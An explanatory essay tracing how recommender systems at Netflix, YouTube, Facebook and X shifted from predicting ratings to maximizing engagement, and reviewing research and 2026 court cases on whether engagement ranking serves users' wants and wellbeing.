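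In 1998, Sergey Brin and Larry Page concluded that it was crucial to have a competitive search engine that was "transparent and in the academic realm". Google became a company later that year and began selling advertisements alongside its search results in 2000.

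## How did engagement become what recommender systems maximize?

A company that sells advertisements has a reason to keep people on its site. But one of the clearest records of recommender systems shifting from predicting ratings to raising activity comes from Netflix, which at the time made its money from subscriptions. In 2006, Netflix offered a prize for better predictions of how many stars a customer would give a film. By 2015, it judged its recommender system by how long members watched and whether they kept paying.

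### The Netflix Prize

Netflix, which then rented DVDs by mail, offered $1 million to anyone who could make its rating predictions 10% more accurate. It released about 100 million ratings, from 1 to 5 stars, that some 480,000 customers had given to 18,000 films (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012, *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*). Contestants had to predict 2.8 million more ratings that Netflix kept secret. A team could upload its predictions once a day, and a server compared them with the true ratings, as *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* explains.

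The server calculated the root mean squared error, or RMSE:

RMSE = √((e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n)

where each e is the difference between a predicted rating and the true one. If a program predicts 4, 3 and 2 stars for three films, and the customer gives them 5, 3 and 4, the errors are 1, 0 and 2. The mean of their squares is 5/3, so the RMSE is about 1.29.

RMSE was a good measure for a contest, because anyone could compute it and nobody could dispute the winner. It is less good at measuring the quality of recommendations. Suppose a customer would give *Casablanca* 5 stars and *Jaws* 4. One program predicts 4.4 for *Casablanca* and 4.5 for *Jaws*, so its RMSE is about 0.55. Another predicts 4 and 3, so its RMSE is 1, but only this second program recommends *Casablanca* first.

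Netflix knew it had simplified the problem. In *Big & Personal* (2013), Xavier Amatriain, who worked there, called rating error a "proxy question" that was easier to evaluate and quantify than the quality of recommendations. A year into the contest, the leading team had improved the predictions by 8.43% by combining 107 algorithms, which took more than 2,000 hours of work. Netflix used the best two in its own system. One of them, matrix factorization, gives every customer and every film a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. Alone, it had an RMSE of 0.8914, a typical error of a little under one star. Blending the two algorithms reduced this to 0.88.

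The team that won the full prize in 2009 blended hundreds of models. Netflix tried some of the new methods and decided that the extra accuracy didn't seem to justify the engineering effort. There may not have been much accuracy left to gain, because people rate the same film differently on different days, and this limits how accurately any program can predict their ratings. Amatriain thought this limit was fairly close to the target Netflix had set.

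By then Netflix was turning into a streaming service. When it posted discs, a star rating was the main evidence that a customer had watched the film at all, as Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) explain in *The Netflix Recommender System*. Streaming recorded what each member watched, at what time and on which device, and also which recommendations she passed over. Amatriain gives a basic version of a ranking formula that combines two kinds of information:

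score = w₁ × popularity + w₂ × predicted rating + b

The constant b is the same for every film, so it doesn't affect the order. Software learns the weights w₁ and w₂ from past examples. Contestants had only needed to predict ratings, but here the predicted rating was one input for predicting what a member would "play and enjoy".

### What a subscriber's hours are worth

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt defended the new aim with an argument about revenue. Netflix earned its money from monthly fees, and members could easily cancel. If a change to the recommendations made more people stay, it had probably made the service more valuable to them, so maximizing revenue was "fairly equivalent" to maximizing value. Few advertising companies could make this argument as convincingly. It works best for members who are thinking of leaving, because those who would stay anyway pay the same fee however much they value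 the service that month.

Retention is also hard to measure. In a typical test, Netflix gave randomly chosen groups of members different versions of an algorithm for two to six months. If half the members kept their subscriptions, it needed about 2 million people in each group to detect a difference in retention of 0.1 percentage points. Netflix had found that viewing time was strongly correlated with retention, so it measured both.

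More of these tests raised viewing time alone than raised both viewing time and retention. When only viewing time rises, members may be enjoying Netflix more, but not enough to affect cancellations, or they may just be watching more. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt recognized that counting hours gave far too much credit to series, because a long series can fill several weeks and a film only one evening. Counting distinct titles probably gave too much credit to films.

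They trusted these tests over what people said they wanted. Netflix compared two lists of programmes similar to *House of Cards*. People tended to prefer the list that looked more relevant, which included the original British version, but the list that relied more on popularity did better in the test, meaning it was better at raising viewing or retention. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt took this as a failure of intuition, but people who picked the other list may have been right that it was more relevant.

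### Hooking the listener

The anthropologist Nick Seaver spent time with developers of music recommender systems in the United States between 2011 and 2016. One of them, the chief scientist at a personalized radio company, whom Seaver calls Mike, said his job was to make sure the music was awesome. But during a listener's first week, Mike explained, "I'm just trying to get you hooked," so the software played hits to bring the listener back.

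In *Captivating algorithms*, Seaver (2018) found this way of talking surprisingly common. He calls the measures that went with it "captivation metrics", which include the number of daily or monthly users and "dwell time", the length of a visit. RMSE compares predictions with ratings at one moment, whereas captivation metrics measure whether people keep using a service over time.

In Seaver's account, several changes contributed to the shift. Researchers were finding it harder to reduce RMSE, and surveys suggested that reducing it beyond a certain point didn't make users more satisfied. The organizers of a 2012 workshop in Dublin reported a general consensus that RMSE was an inadequate proxy for satisfaction. Two years later, Seaver saw Netflix's head of algorithm engineering show a slide with an enormous, crossed-out "RMSE". Meanwhile, the field's centre had moved from universities to companies,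 whose streaming services recorded every skip and repeat. These companies could now test small changes weekly or even daily.

Developers also came to trust these records more than ratings. Seaver traces this attitude to behaviourism, the school of psychology that studies what people do instead of what they report. Popular business books such as Nir Eyal's *Hooked* (2014), a guide to building habit-forming products, spread similar ideas.

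Seaver attributes the dominance of implicit signals to streaming, constant testing and commercial pressure, and does not trace it to the early reading-time studies. The justification for filtering also changed. Designers in the 1990s had promised relief from information overload. According to *Book Review* (2024), a review of Seaver's later book *Computing Taste*, commercial demands soon replaced this story with one about capturing users.

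Seaver's interviews are better evidence of how developers understood their work than of what any particular algorithm did. They show that many developers sincerely wanted to help listeners, while business staff wanted to capture them. Both groups could accept the same metric if continued use counted as satisfaction. Mike saw no contradiction between working in his listeners' interest and trying to get them addicted.

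### YouTube counts minutes

In 2012 YouTube began to favour time watched over views when recommending videos, and told video makers why. Recommending videos that drew views had rewarded titles and thumbnails that made people click, even if they left within seconds. YouTube changed its suggested videos in March. It changed search later that year, as Adweek reported in *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views*.

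YouTube explained in an August post that the software now favoured videos that increased a viewer's total time on the site, including time spent on whatever she watched next. YouTube reasoned that if people watched more, they were happier with what they had found. More watching also created more opportunities for revenue. The post doesn't mention any earlier research on reading time.

The complaint about clicks was sound, since a viewer who abandons a video after five seconds probably hasn't enjoyed it. The evidence of success was weaker. YouTube pointed out that viewing time had risen immediately, but its software was now designed to increase viewing time. The rise showed that the software worked but didn't show whether viewers were happier.

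YouTube also wanted to compete with television. In 2012 people watched over 4 billion hours of its videos a month, or roughly 130 million hours a day. Dinzeo reported in *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial* (2026) that in 2013 YouTube set a "big, hairy, audacious goal" of 1 billion hours a day by the end of 2016, about seven and a half times the 2012 figure.

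*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes YouTube's recommender system of that period. It used two neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting many internal numbers to fit examples. The first picked a few hundred candidates from millions of videos, and the second ranked them. Both learned from what people watched, because YouTube had far more data on viewing than on likes or survey answers.

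The ranking network had to estimate how many minutes of viewing YouTube would get, on average, from each impression, meaning each time it showed someone a certain video. To do this, its designers modified logistic regression, a standard method for predicting clicks. Suppose k of N similar impressions lead to a click, and the people who click watch for T minutes in total. Ordinary logistic regression counts every impression once and learns the odds of a click, which are k/(N − k).

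YouTube instead counted each clicked impression as many times as the number of minutes watched, and each unclicked impression once. If q is the probability that the model assigns to a click, training looks for the q that maximizes

T × ln q + (N − k) × ln(1 − q)

The slope of this expression is T/q − (N − k)/(1 − q). Setting it to zero gives

q / (1 − q) = T / (N − k)

The left side is the odds the model learns. Although the model nominally predicts clicks, these odds are the total minutes watched divided by the number of unclicked impressions. YouTube wants T/N, the minutes watched per impression, which nearly equals the odds when few people click.

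For example, suppose 100 impressions of a video lead to 4 clicks and 20 minutes of viewing. The learned odds are 20/96, or about 0.208, which is about 4% higher than the true average of 20/100, or 0.2 minutes per impression. A video with a misleading thumbnail might get 10 clicks from 100 impressions, but only one minute of viewing per click. Its odds are 10/90, or about 0.11, so it ranks below the first video, although it would rank higher if YouTube ranked by clicks.

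The approximation fails when clicks are common. If 50 of 100 people click on a video and watch for 15 minutes in total, the learned odds are 15/50, or 0.3, twice the true average of 0.15. This video would wrongly rank above the one watched for 20 minutes. Covington and colleagues could accept the approximation because only a small fraction of YouTube's impressions led to clicks.

Ranking videos by watch time solved the problem of misleading thumbnails, but it counted minutes viewers regretted the same as minutes they were glad to have spent. By 2019 YouTube was looking for a measure of "quality watch time", according to Fortune (2019), and its executives talked about rewarding videos for responsibility. YouTube declined to discuss the new measures or say whether it had abandoned watch time.

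### Adding up likes and comments

A video site can measure engagement in minutes watched, but people on a social network respond to a post in many different ways. They may like it, argue in the comments or send it to a friend, and there is no natural way to say how much one of these actions is worth relative to another. A company that scores posts by a weighted sum of the probabilities of each action, as X does, has to decide this when it sets the weights.

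If the weights are points, a post's score is the number of points the company can expect from showing it, so putting the highest scores at the top is a straightforward way to collect points. Even perfectly accurate predictions can produce an order that is bad for readers, because the weights may be wrong.

Here is an invented example, in which a like counts 1 and a comment counts 15.

| Post | Probability of a like | Probability of a comment | Score |
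|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65 |

Post B comes first. If A is a friend's photograph and B is an insulting remark about a football club, readers may well say that they value A more, but the formula does not account for this. The order depends entirely on the weight of a comment, w. A's score is 0.20 + 0.01w and B's is 0.05 + 0.04w, so A comes first if w is below 5 and B if it is above 5.

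A company can correct the order by adding a prediction of readers' survey answers to the score. Suppose 60% of readers would say that A was worth their time and 30% would say so of B. If the prediction has weight s, A's score becomes 0.35 + 0.6s and B's becomes 0.65 + 0.3s. A moves to the top only if s is greater than 1. With a weight of 0.5, B would still come first, although the company could truthfully say that it uses surveys.

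### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook used surveys well before it introduced its best-known formula. Facebook's *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* (2016) describes a panel of over a thousand people who rated their experience every day. Facebook also asked tens of thousands of people a day to rate, from one to five stars, how much they had wanted to see particular stories. From the answers, Facebook could learn that people valued a story even when they didn't click, like or comment.

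In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would favour posts that start conversations, especially between friends and relatives. It already ranked posts partly by how many people reacted to, commented on or shared them, as Mosseri explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018). Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, cited research that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, and they did.

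Internal documents described in Hagey and Horwitz's *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021) reveal another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people had been writing fewer original posts for years, and some at the company feared that users might eventually leave altogether. The two motives were compatible. An employee remarked in a training video that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

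Facebook measured its success with a points system:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare; RSVP | 30 |

Facebook gave a reaction such as a heart or an angry face five times as many points as a like because it took the reaction as a sign of a stronger emotional impression, according to Nieman Lab (2021). Four significant comments were worth more than a hundred likes. Facebook then multiplied these points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

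Facebook based the weights partly on a survey, reported by KEYT, of more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. But the questions were about exchanges people took part in, and Facebook used the same formula to rank exchanges they might only read. Someone may be glad of a long comment on her own holiday photographs without wanting to read a long quarrel between two acquaintances.

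The change worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Posts from close connections were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. However, in repeated surveys that summer, many users said that the quality of their feeds had fallen. This suggests that continued use doesn't necessarily mean satisfaction. People may have kept coming back because their friends were on Facebook, which would have made leaving harder than cancelling Netflix.

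Publishers adapted to the formula. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained in an email to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". He had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped by 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's data scientists reached a similar conclusion, writing that the approach had "unhealthy side effects" on public content such as politics and news.

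One Polish political party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own explanations, and a party may find it convenient to blame an algorithm for its tone. A Facebook spokesman pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a fair answer to the claim that the formula divided society, but it doesn't address the narrower claim in the internal memos that the formula rewarded divisive posts.

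Facebook's staff proposed remedies, including removing "downstream MSI" (MSI stands for "meaningful social interactions"), a boost for posts that people further down a chain of reshares were likely to share or comment on. Early tests showed that reducing the boost helped to limit false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook reduced it for civic and health information. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", so Facebook could reject a fix for lowering the same metric that had caused the problem.

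Other corrections went further. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, Facebook eventually cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero after internal research found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation and poor-quality news. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, it also lowered the maximum multiplier for live videos' scores from 600 to 60. An index of internal documents that Gizmodo published includes one on filtering bullying and "engagement-bait" out of the metric. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less emphasis to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw ranking, said the drawbacks of engagement measures outweighed their benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

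### Disclosures and trials in 2026

Companies now describe their recommender systems more openly, though mostly by listing the information the systems use. Netflix tells its members that it considers what they have watched and for how long, the time of day, their devices and languages, and what people with similar tastes watch. It says it does not use age or gender. According to PPC Land, a YouTube director named Beaupré explained that the software builds a new ranking when a viewer opens the app, based on her watch history, the time of day and her device. Such lists help a user understand why she sees different things on her phone and her television, but not what the ranking is for. Two companies could use the same information, one to predict what she will watch longest and the other to predict what she will be glad to have watched.

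Courts have obtained more direct evidence of companies' aims. In a trial in Los Angeles in early 2026, a young woman's lawyers argued that Instagram and YouTube had addicted and harmed her as a child. They showed the jury internal Google documents that compared some of the company's products to a casino, and messages in which a Meta employee said Instagram was "like a drug", according to Fortune (2026). Google's lawyer replied that the woman had testified she wasn't addicted to YouTube. Remarks by individual employees, however, reveal little about what the ranking software maximized.

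YouTube's billion-hour goal is stronger evidence, because it was a target for the whole company. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering, had to defend it in court. He testified that "YouTube is not designed to maximise time" and that the aim was to give people value (The Star, *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction*, 2026). Company documents shown to him indicated that engagement was a priority. His statement also fits poorly with the 2016 system, which generally ranked videos by a simple function of expected watch time. It may well describe the present system, though, and a company can pursue a watch-time target while rejecting some ways of reaching it.

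On 25 March the jury found against both companies, as Common Dreams reported in *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, which held them liable for harming the woman's health by designing their services to be addictive, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies appealed in July, as reported in Huamani's *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform* (2026) and the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). The verdict concerned the design of whole services and the harm to one person, so it doesn't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement.

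Meta settled a larger case against it, in Oakland, before a verdict. On 26 August it agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram to resolve claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

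## Does ranking by engagement give people what they want?

A jury's verdict on whether an app harmed one woman doesn't show whether ranking by engagement usually gives people what they want. Designers in the 1990s often assumed that what people do shows what they want. To test this, researchers need to compare people's behaviour with other evidence of what they want. They have asked people about particular posts, let them limit their own future use, and checked whether they come back. These measures also have faults, and their results differ.

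### Two selves and a bowl of chips

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a social media company to the host of a party. A guest eats nearly all the potato chips in front of her. The host concludes that she loves them and refills the bowl, but she may be hoping that he will take it away. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably have been right. In their model, the company also wants only to please its users, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour rather than from advertising.

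In the model, a user with an impulsive self and a reflective self watches videos one after another. While her reflective self is still interested, each video is worth v to it on average. Watching a video also means giving up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each video, her reflective self wants another with probability q. Once it has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to it, but with probability p the impulsive self moves on to the next video before the reflective self can act. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the videos.

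On average she wants 1/(1 − q) videos, and then watches another p/(1 − p) that she doesn't want:

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value is negative, her reflective self doesn't open the app at all. Here are four invented feeds, with W = 1:

| Feed | v | q | p | Videos watched | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
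| Interesting for longer | 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Harder to stop watching | 3 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
| Padded | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Every change to the original feed doubles her viewing time, so a company that measures only how long she stays cannot tell the changes apart. She is better off only if the change keeps the feed interesting for longer. The padded feed is like a repair guide split into ten short videos. She wants to see each part, but one good video would have served her better.

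Suppose the company keeps making the original feed harder to stop watching. At p = 0.9 she watches 14 videos, for a net value of 1. The company sees her viewing rise steadily until p passes 10/11, or about 0.91, when the net value becomes negative and she gives up the app.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing welfare if no video is very moreish and all are about equally valuable. Moreish videos are not always bad for the user, because they may also be more enjoyable. If v is 3 + 0.8p in the original feed, her net value rises from 10 at p = 0 to 11 at p = 0.5, and then falls. But a company that maximizes viewing will choose a p well above 0.5.

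The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, which is debatable. Someone who planned to watch a documentary and watched comedy instead may have had the better evening. The model also assumes that the user correctly predicts how a visit will go before she opens the app. It shows how engagement and welfare could diverge even with a well-meaning company, but not how far.

### Limits people set for themselves

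A person who always did what she wanted would have no reason to restrict her own future choices. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) used this idea in *Digital Addiction* to measure self-control problems. Their 2020 experiment included roughly 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64, according to their policy brief, *Digital addiction*. They offered people temporary payments for using social media less and let people set limits on their own future screen time.

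The limits substantially reduced use, which suggests that people had been using social media more than they wanted to. The payments still affected use after they ended, which suggests that use is habit-forming. People also took too little account of how habits form, and were partly unaware of their lack of self-control. This casts doubt on the assumption that a user correctly predicts her visits. If she underestimates p, she may keep opening an app that leaves her worse off.

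Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems account for almost a third of social media use. On that estimate, someone who spends three hours a day on social media would spend a little over two without those problems. Participants also said they were less likely to lose sleep or use their phones to procrastinate, according to Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real*.

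This is a large gap between behaviour and wants, but the estimate depends on the economic model as well as the data. It also implies that about two-thirds of people's use is unaffected. The experiment did not compare ranked feeds with unranked ones, so we can't tell how much of the excess comes from ranking. People can also spend too long on a chronological feed or on messages from friends.

### What Twitter users said about their tweets

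*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Twitter that tested ranking more directly. Over about two weeks in February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users through an online service for paid tasks. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking had selected for each user, hiding the page so that she couldn't see them. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts she followed. She then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether she wanted Twitter to show her tweets like it.

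The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, an average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. The ranked tweets also expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24 standard deviations) and made readers feel worse about those opponents (by 0.17). Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, because companies test whether people come back after seeing their rankings. Readers did feel slightly happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

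The ranking favoured anger, but overall people still liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones. They liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, so the ranking presumably did better with the rest. This fits the idea that behaviour is a reasonable guide to someone's taste in jokes or football but a worse one in politics, where people often respond to things they dislike.

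Milli and colleagues then tried ranking tweets by users' stated preferences. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not want to, and kept the ten highest-scoring of her roughly twenty tweets. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, and it made people happier.

The drawback of ranking by stated preferences is that it reduced hostility mainly by removing tweets from the other side. A Democrat would see fewer Republicans attacking Democrats, but about as many Democrats attacking Republicans. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without such attacks, hostility fell greatly and people saw no more of their own side than before. It's unclear whether this would work as well with the thousands of tweets Twitter can choose from. A Facebook study they cite found that using stated preferences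 reduced the share of posts from people of the user's own race or religion, so the drawback may be specific to politics.

If people say they want to read attacks on their opponents, a feed that includes those attacks gives them what they say they want. The objection that this may be bad for public debate, or for the people under attack, is about the feed's effects rather than whether it gives people what they want.

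The audit had other limits. Its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users as a whole. They had to consider every tweet, whereas most people scroll past many. The ranked feed also partly shaped the chronological tweets, because people often discover accounts to follow through it.

### Why replies mislead

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined whether a feed fits what a person cares about more generally, which a survey about single posts can't show. Their study covered 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They asked each person about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security, and used a language model to identify which values each post expressed.

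They then compared the order in which a person ranked the values with the order in her feed. A score of 1 means the two orders are the same, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 means they are unrelated. Posts from the accounts people followed scored 0.30 on average, so people mostly followed accounts that shared their values. But among those posts, X's software tended to promote the ones that expressed other values, with an average score of −0.15. The average was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A repeat of the study found −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

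These correlations are weak. They also describe which posts the software favoured from the accounts a person followed, so her feed as a whole could still match her values fairly well. The more interesting finding is that different kinds of engagement gave different results:

| Behaviour | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

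The posts people liked or reposted usually fitted their values, but the posts they replied to often didn't, probably because many replies are arguments. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, yet code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats argue with posts they object to, and that the software counts the replies as interest and shows them more such posts.

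That explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers recorded only 961 acts of engagement that they could match with values, from 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, that would be about 65 replies. If the explanation is right, X could fix part of the problem by changing one weight and still use engagement as a signal.

### Turning the ranking off

The simplest alternative to engagement ranking is to show the newest posts first. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. Those users spent much less time on both services and were less active, according to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both services, but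 less uncivil content on Facebook.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that over three months without Meta's normal ranking, users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. The share of views that went to untrustworthy content rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. But Meta's normal ranking used measures of quality as well as engagement, so the comparison doesn't show that ranking by engagement alone keeps untrustworthy posts out.

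In the two-selves model, the fall in time spent could mean that the chronological feed was duller or that it was easier to leave. The experiment found no significant effect on affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. A companion experiment cut the number of posts people saw from politically like-minded sources. Nyhan and colleagues report in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* that this reduced uncivil content and posts from repeat spreaders of misinformation but did not change polarization.

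Turning a ranking off after years of use may not undo its effects, so these results don't establish that ranking has little effect on people's attitudes. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both turning the ranking on and turning it off. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X to keep to either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the study, 76% had used the ranked feed and the rest had used the chronological one.

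Among people who had used the chronological feed, 82% of those who switched to the ranked feed used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who did not switch. The ranked feed also made some of their political views more conservative, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. It had no significant effect on affective polarization or life satisfaction. Among people who had used the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one changed none of these political views.

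One reason for the difference is that people started following conservative activists whom the ranked feed had shown them, and kept following them after switching it off. A chronological feed therefore preserves some of the effects of earlier ranking, so it is not a neutral record of what a person would have chosen for herself. This also makes the null results of 2020 less reassuring. Whether such changes in whom people follow should count as changes in what they want is a separate problem.

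In the experiment, the ranked feed increased use without making people measurably more or less satisfied with their lives. But seven weeks on a different feed is a small change in most people's lives, and the people who had avoided X's default may have been unusual.

### Changing the ranking instead

Researchers have recently found ways to rearrange a feed without the company's help. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues did this on X before the 2024 presidential election, using a browser extension and a language model that identified hostile posts. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025) describes two parallel experiments with a total of 1,256 people. For one week, posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hatred of the other party appeared higher in some people's feeds and lower in others'.

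People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt colder. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* puts the change at about 2 points on a 100-point scale, roughly as much as feelings between the parties shift in the United States over three years. Milli and colleagues report that moving the posts down did not reduce how much people liked and shared. So at least some of the hostility in the feed wasn't necessary for engagement.

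*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with more complicated results. The experiment tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over about six months, starting in September 2024. One ranking moved thoughtful and compassionate posts up, and another did the same while also moving insults and outrage down. A third replaced some political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. The fourth added posts that both parties would probably value, and the fifth added news from a range of credible sources.

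Taken together, the new rankings reduced the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 1.5 points out of 100. They reduced active time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but increased it on X by 0.32. Outsiders increased time on X by changing its ranking for other reasons, so X's own ranking was evidently not keeping people there as long as it could have, at least on desktop computers, where the extension could change their feeds.

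But people reported slightly worse experiences on the services, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this decline came from the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Both probably replaced posts that people enjoyed with posts from strangers. The ranking that moved insults and outrage down reduced polarization without a significant decline in people's reported experiences.

A feed can be better for society but slightly worse for its reader. Stray and colleagues chose reduced polarization as a goal because they thought it was good for democracy, though their users had not asked for it. An agent designed to serve only its user might not add the news.

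### The case for engagement

Economists usually trust what people do more than what they say, because people's answers often fail to predict their behaviour. Companies rely on engagement for a similar reason. Cunningham and colleagues brought together 18 people from universities, an institute and seven large services to compare evidence. Several companies had kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years, and those users spent less time on the service and were less likely to keep using it. Twitter users in one such group, started in 2016, saw about 38% fewer tweets a day, and they saw "marginally abusive" tweets at a rate about 8% higher.

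In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so return visits are better evidence of what the user wants than long sessions. They are still incomplete evidence, because they show only that she expects a visit to be better than nothing. At p = 0.9, she keeps coming back for a net value of 1 when the same company could have offered her 10. Habit or friends who use the same service can also bring her back.

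Surveys are also limited, because companies can ask about only a tiny share of posts and software has to predict what people would have said about the rest. One company reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, though it could do better in some cases. The personalized predictions in the 1996 trial of GroupLens had a higher correlation. The tasks differ, since GroupLens users had volunteered to rate articles, but the comparison shows how little a company may learn from occasional questions.

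People's answers also depend a great deal on how the question is worded. They answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry and whether it would make *people* angry. Most give 4 or 5 out of 5 to a post that was merely worth their time, so YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three kinds of "good" in between. A company can also try different questions until one supports the ranking it already wanted. Cunningham and colleagues mention a claim by former Facebook employees that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

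Giving people buttons and settings doesn't solve the problem either, because few people use them. Most companies said only a few percent of users use any control other than following accounts. When Meta let people hide like counts on posts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. A company that read these choices as preferences would conclude from the first result that almost nobody wanted the counts hidden, and from the second that about a third of people did. At least one of these conclusions must be wrong, and perhaps most people didn't care enough to change the setting.

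### Ranking with more than engagement

Companies can use both surveys and engagement in ranking. Five of the seven services represented at the workshop used predicted survey answers in some way. Cunningham and colleagues also describe scores for a post's quality, such as whether it is informative or clickbait. These scores may come from paid raters, software or fixed rules.

Some of the best evidence comes from comparing short tests with long ones. Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, with about 0.4% more views of posts, but after two years they were less active. YouTube made the opposite kind of change, lowering the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. After three weeks people were watching 0.5% less, but after three months they were watching more than a comparison group.

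Companies usually test a change for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. A company that judged YouTube's change by its effect on viewing at that point might well have rejected it. Much of the apparent conflict between engagement and quality may therefore come from measuring engagement too soon. If clickbait gradually drives people away, even a company that cares only about traffic has a reason to show less clickbait.

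Ranking posts using surveys and negative feedback can improve some results. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether people would say the posts were worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In 2022, it used signals such as clicks on the "X" in the corner of a post to predict which posts people would dislike. Ratings of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%. Pinterest also ranks with such signals, and its chief executive has warned that a feed can otherwise fill up with the "car crash we can't look away from", Social Media Today reported.

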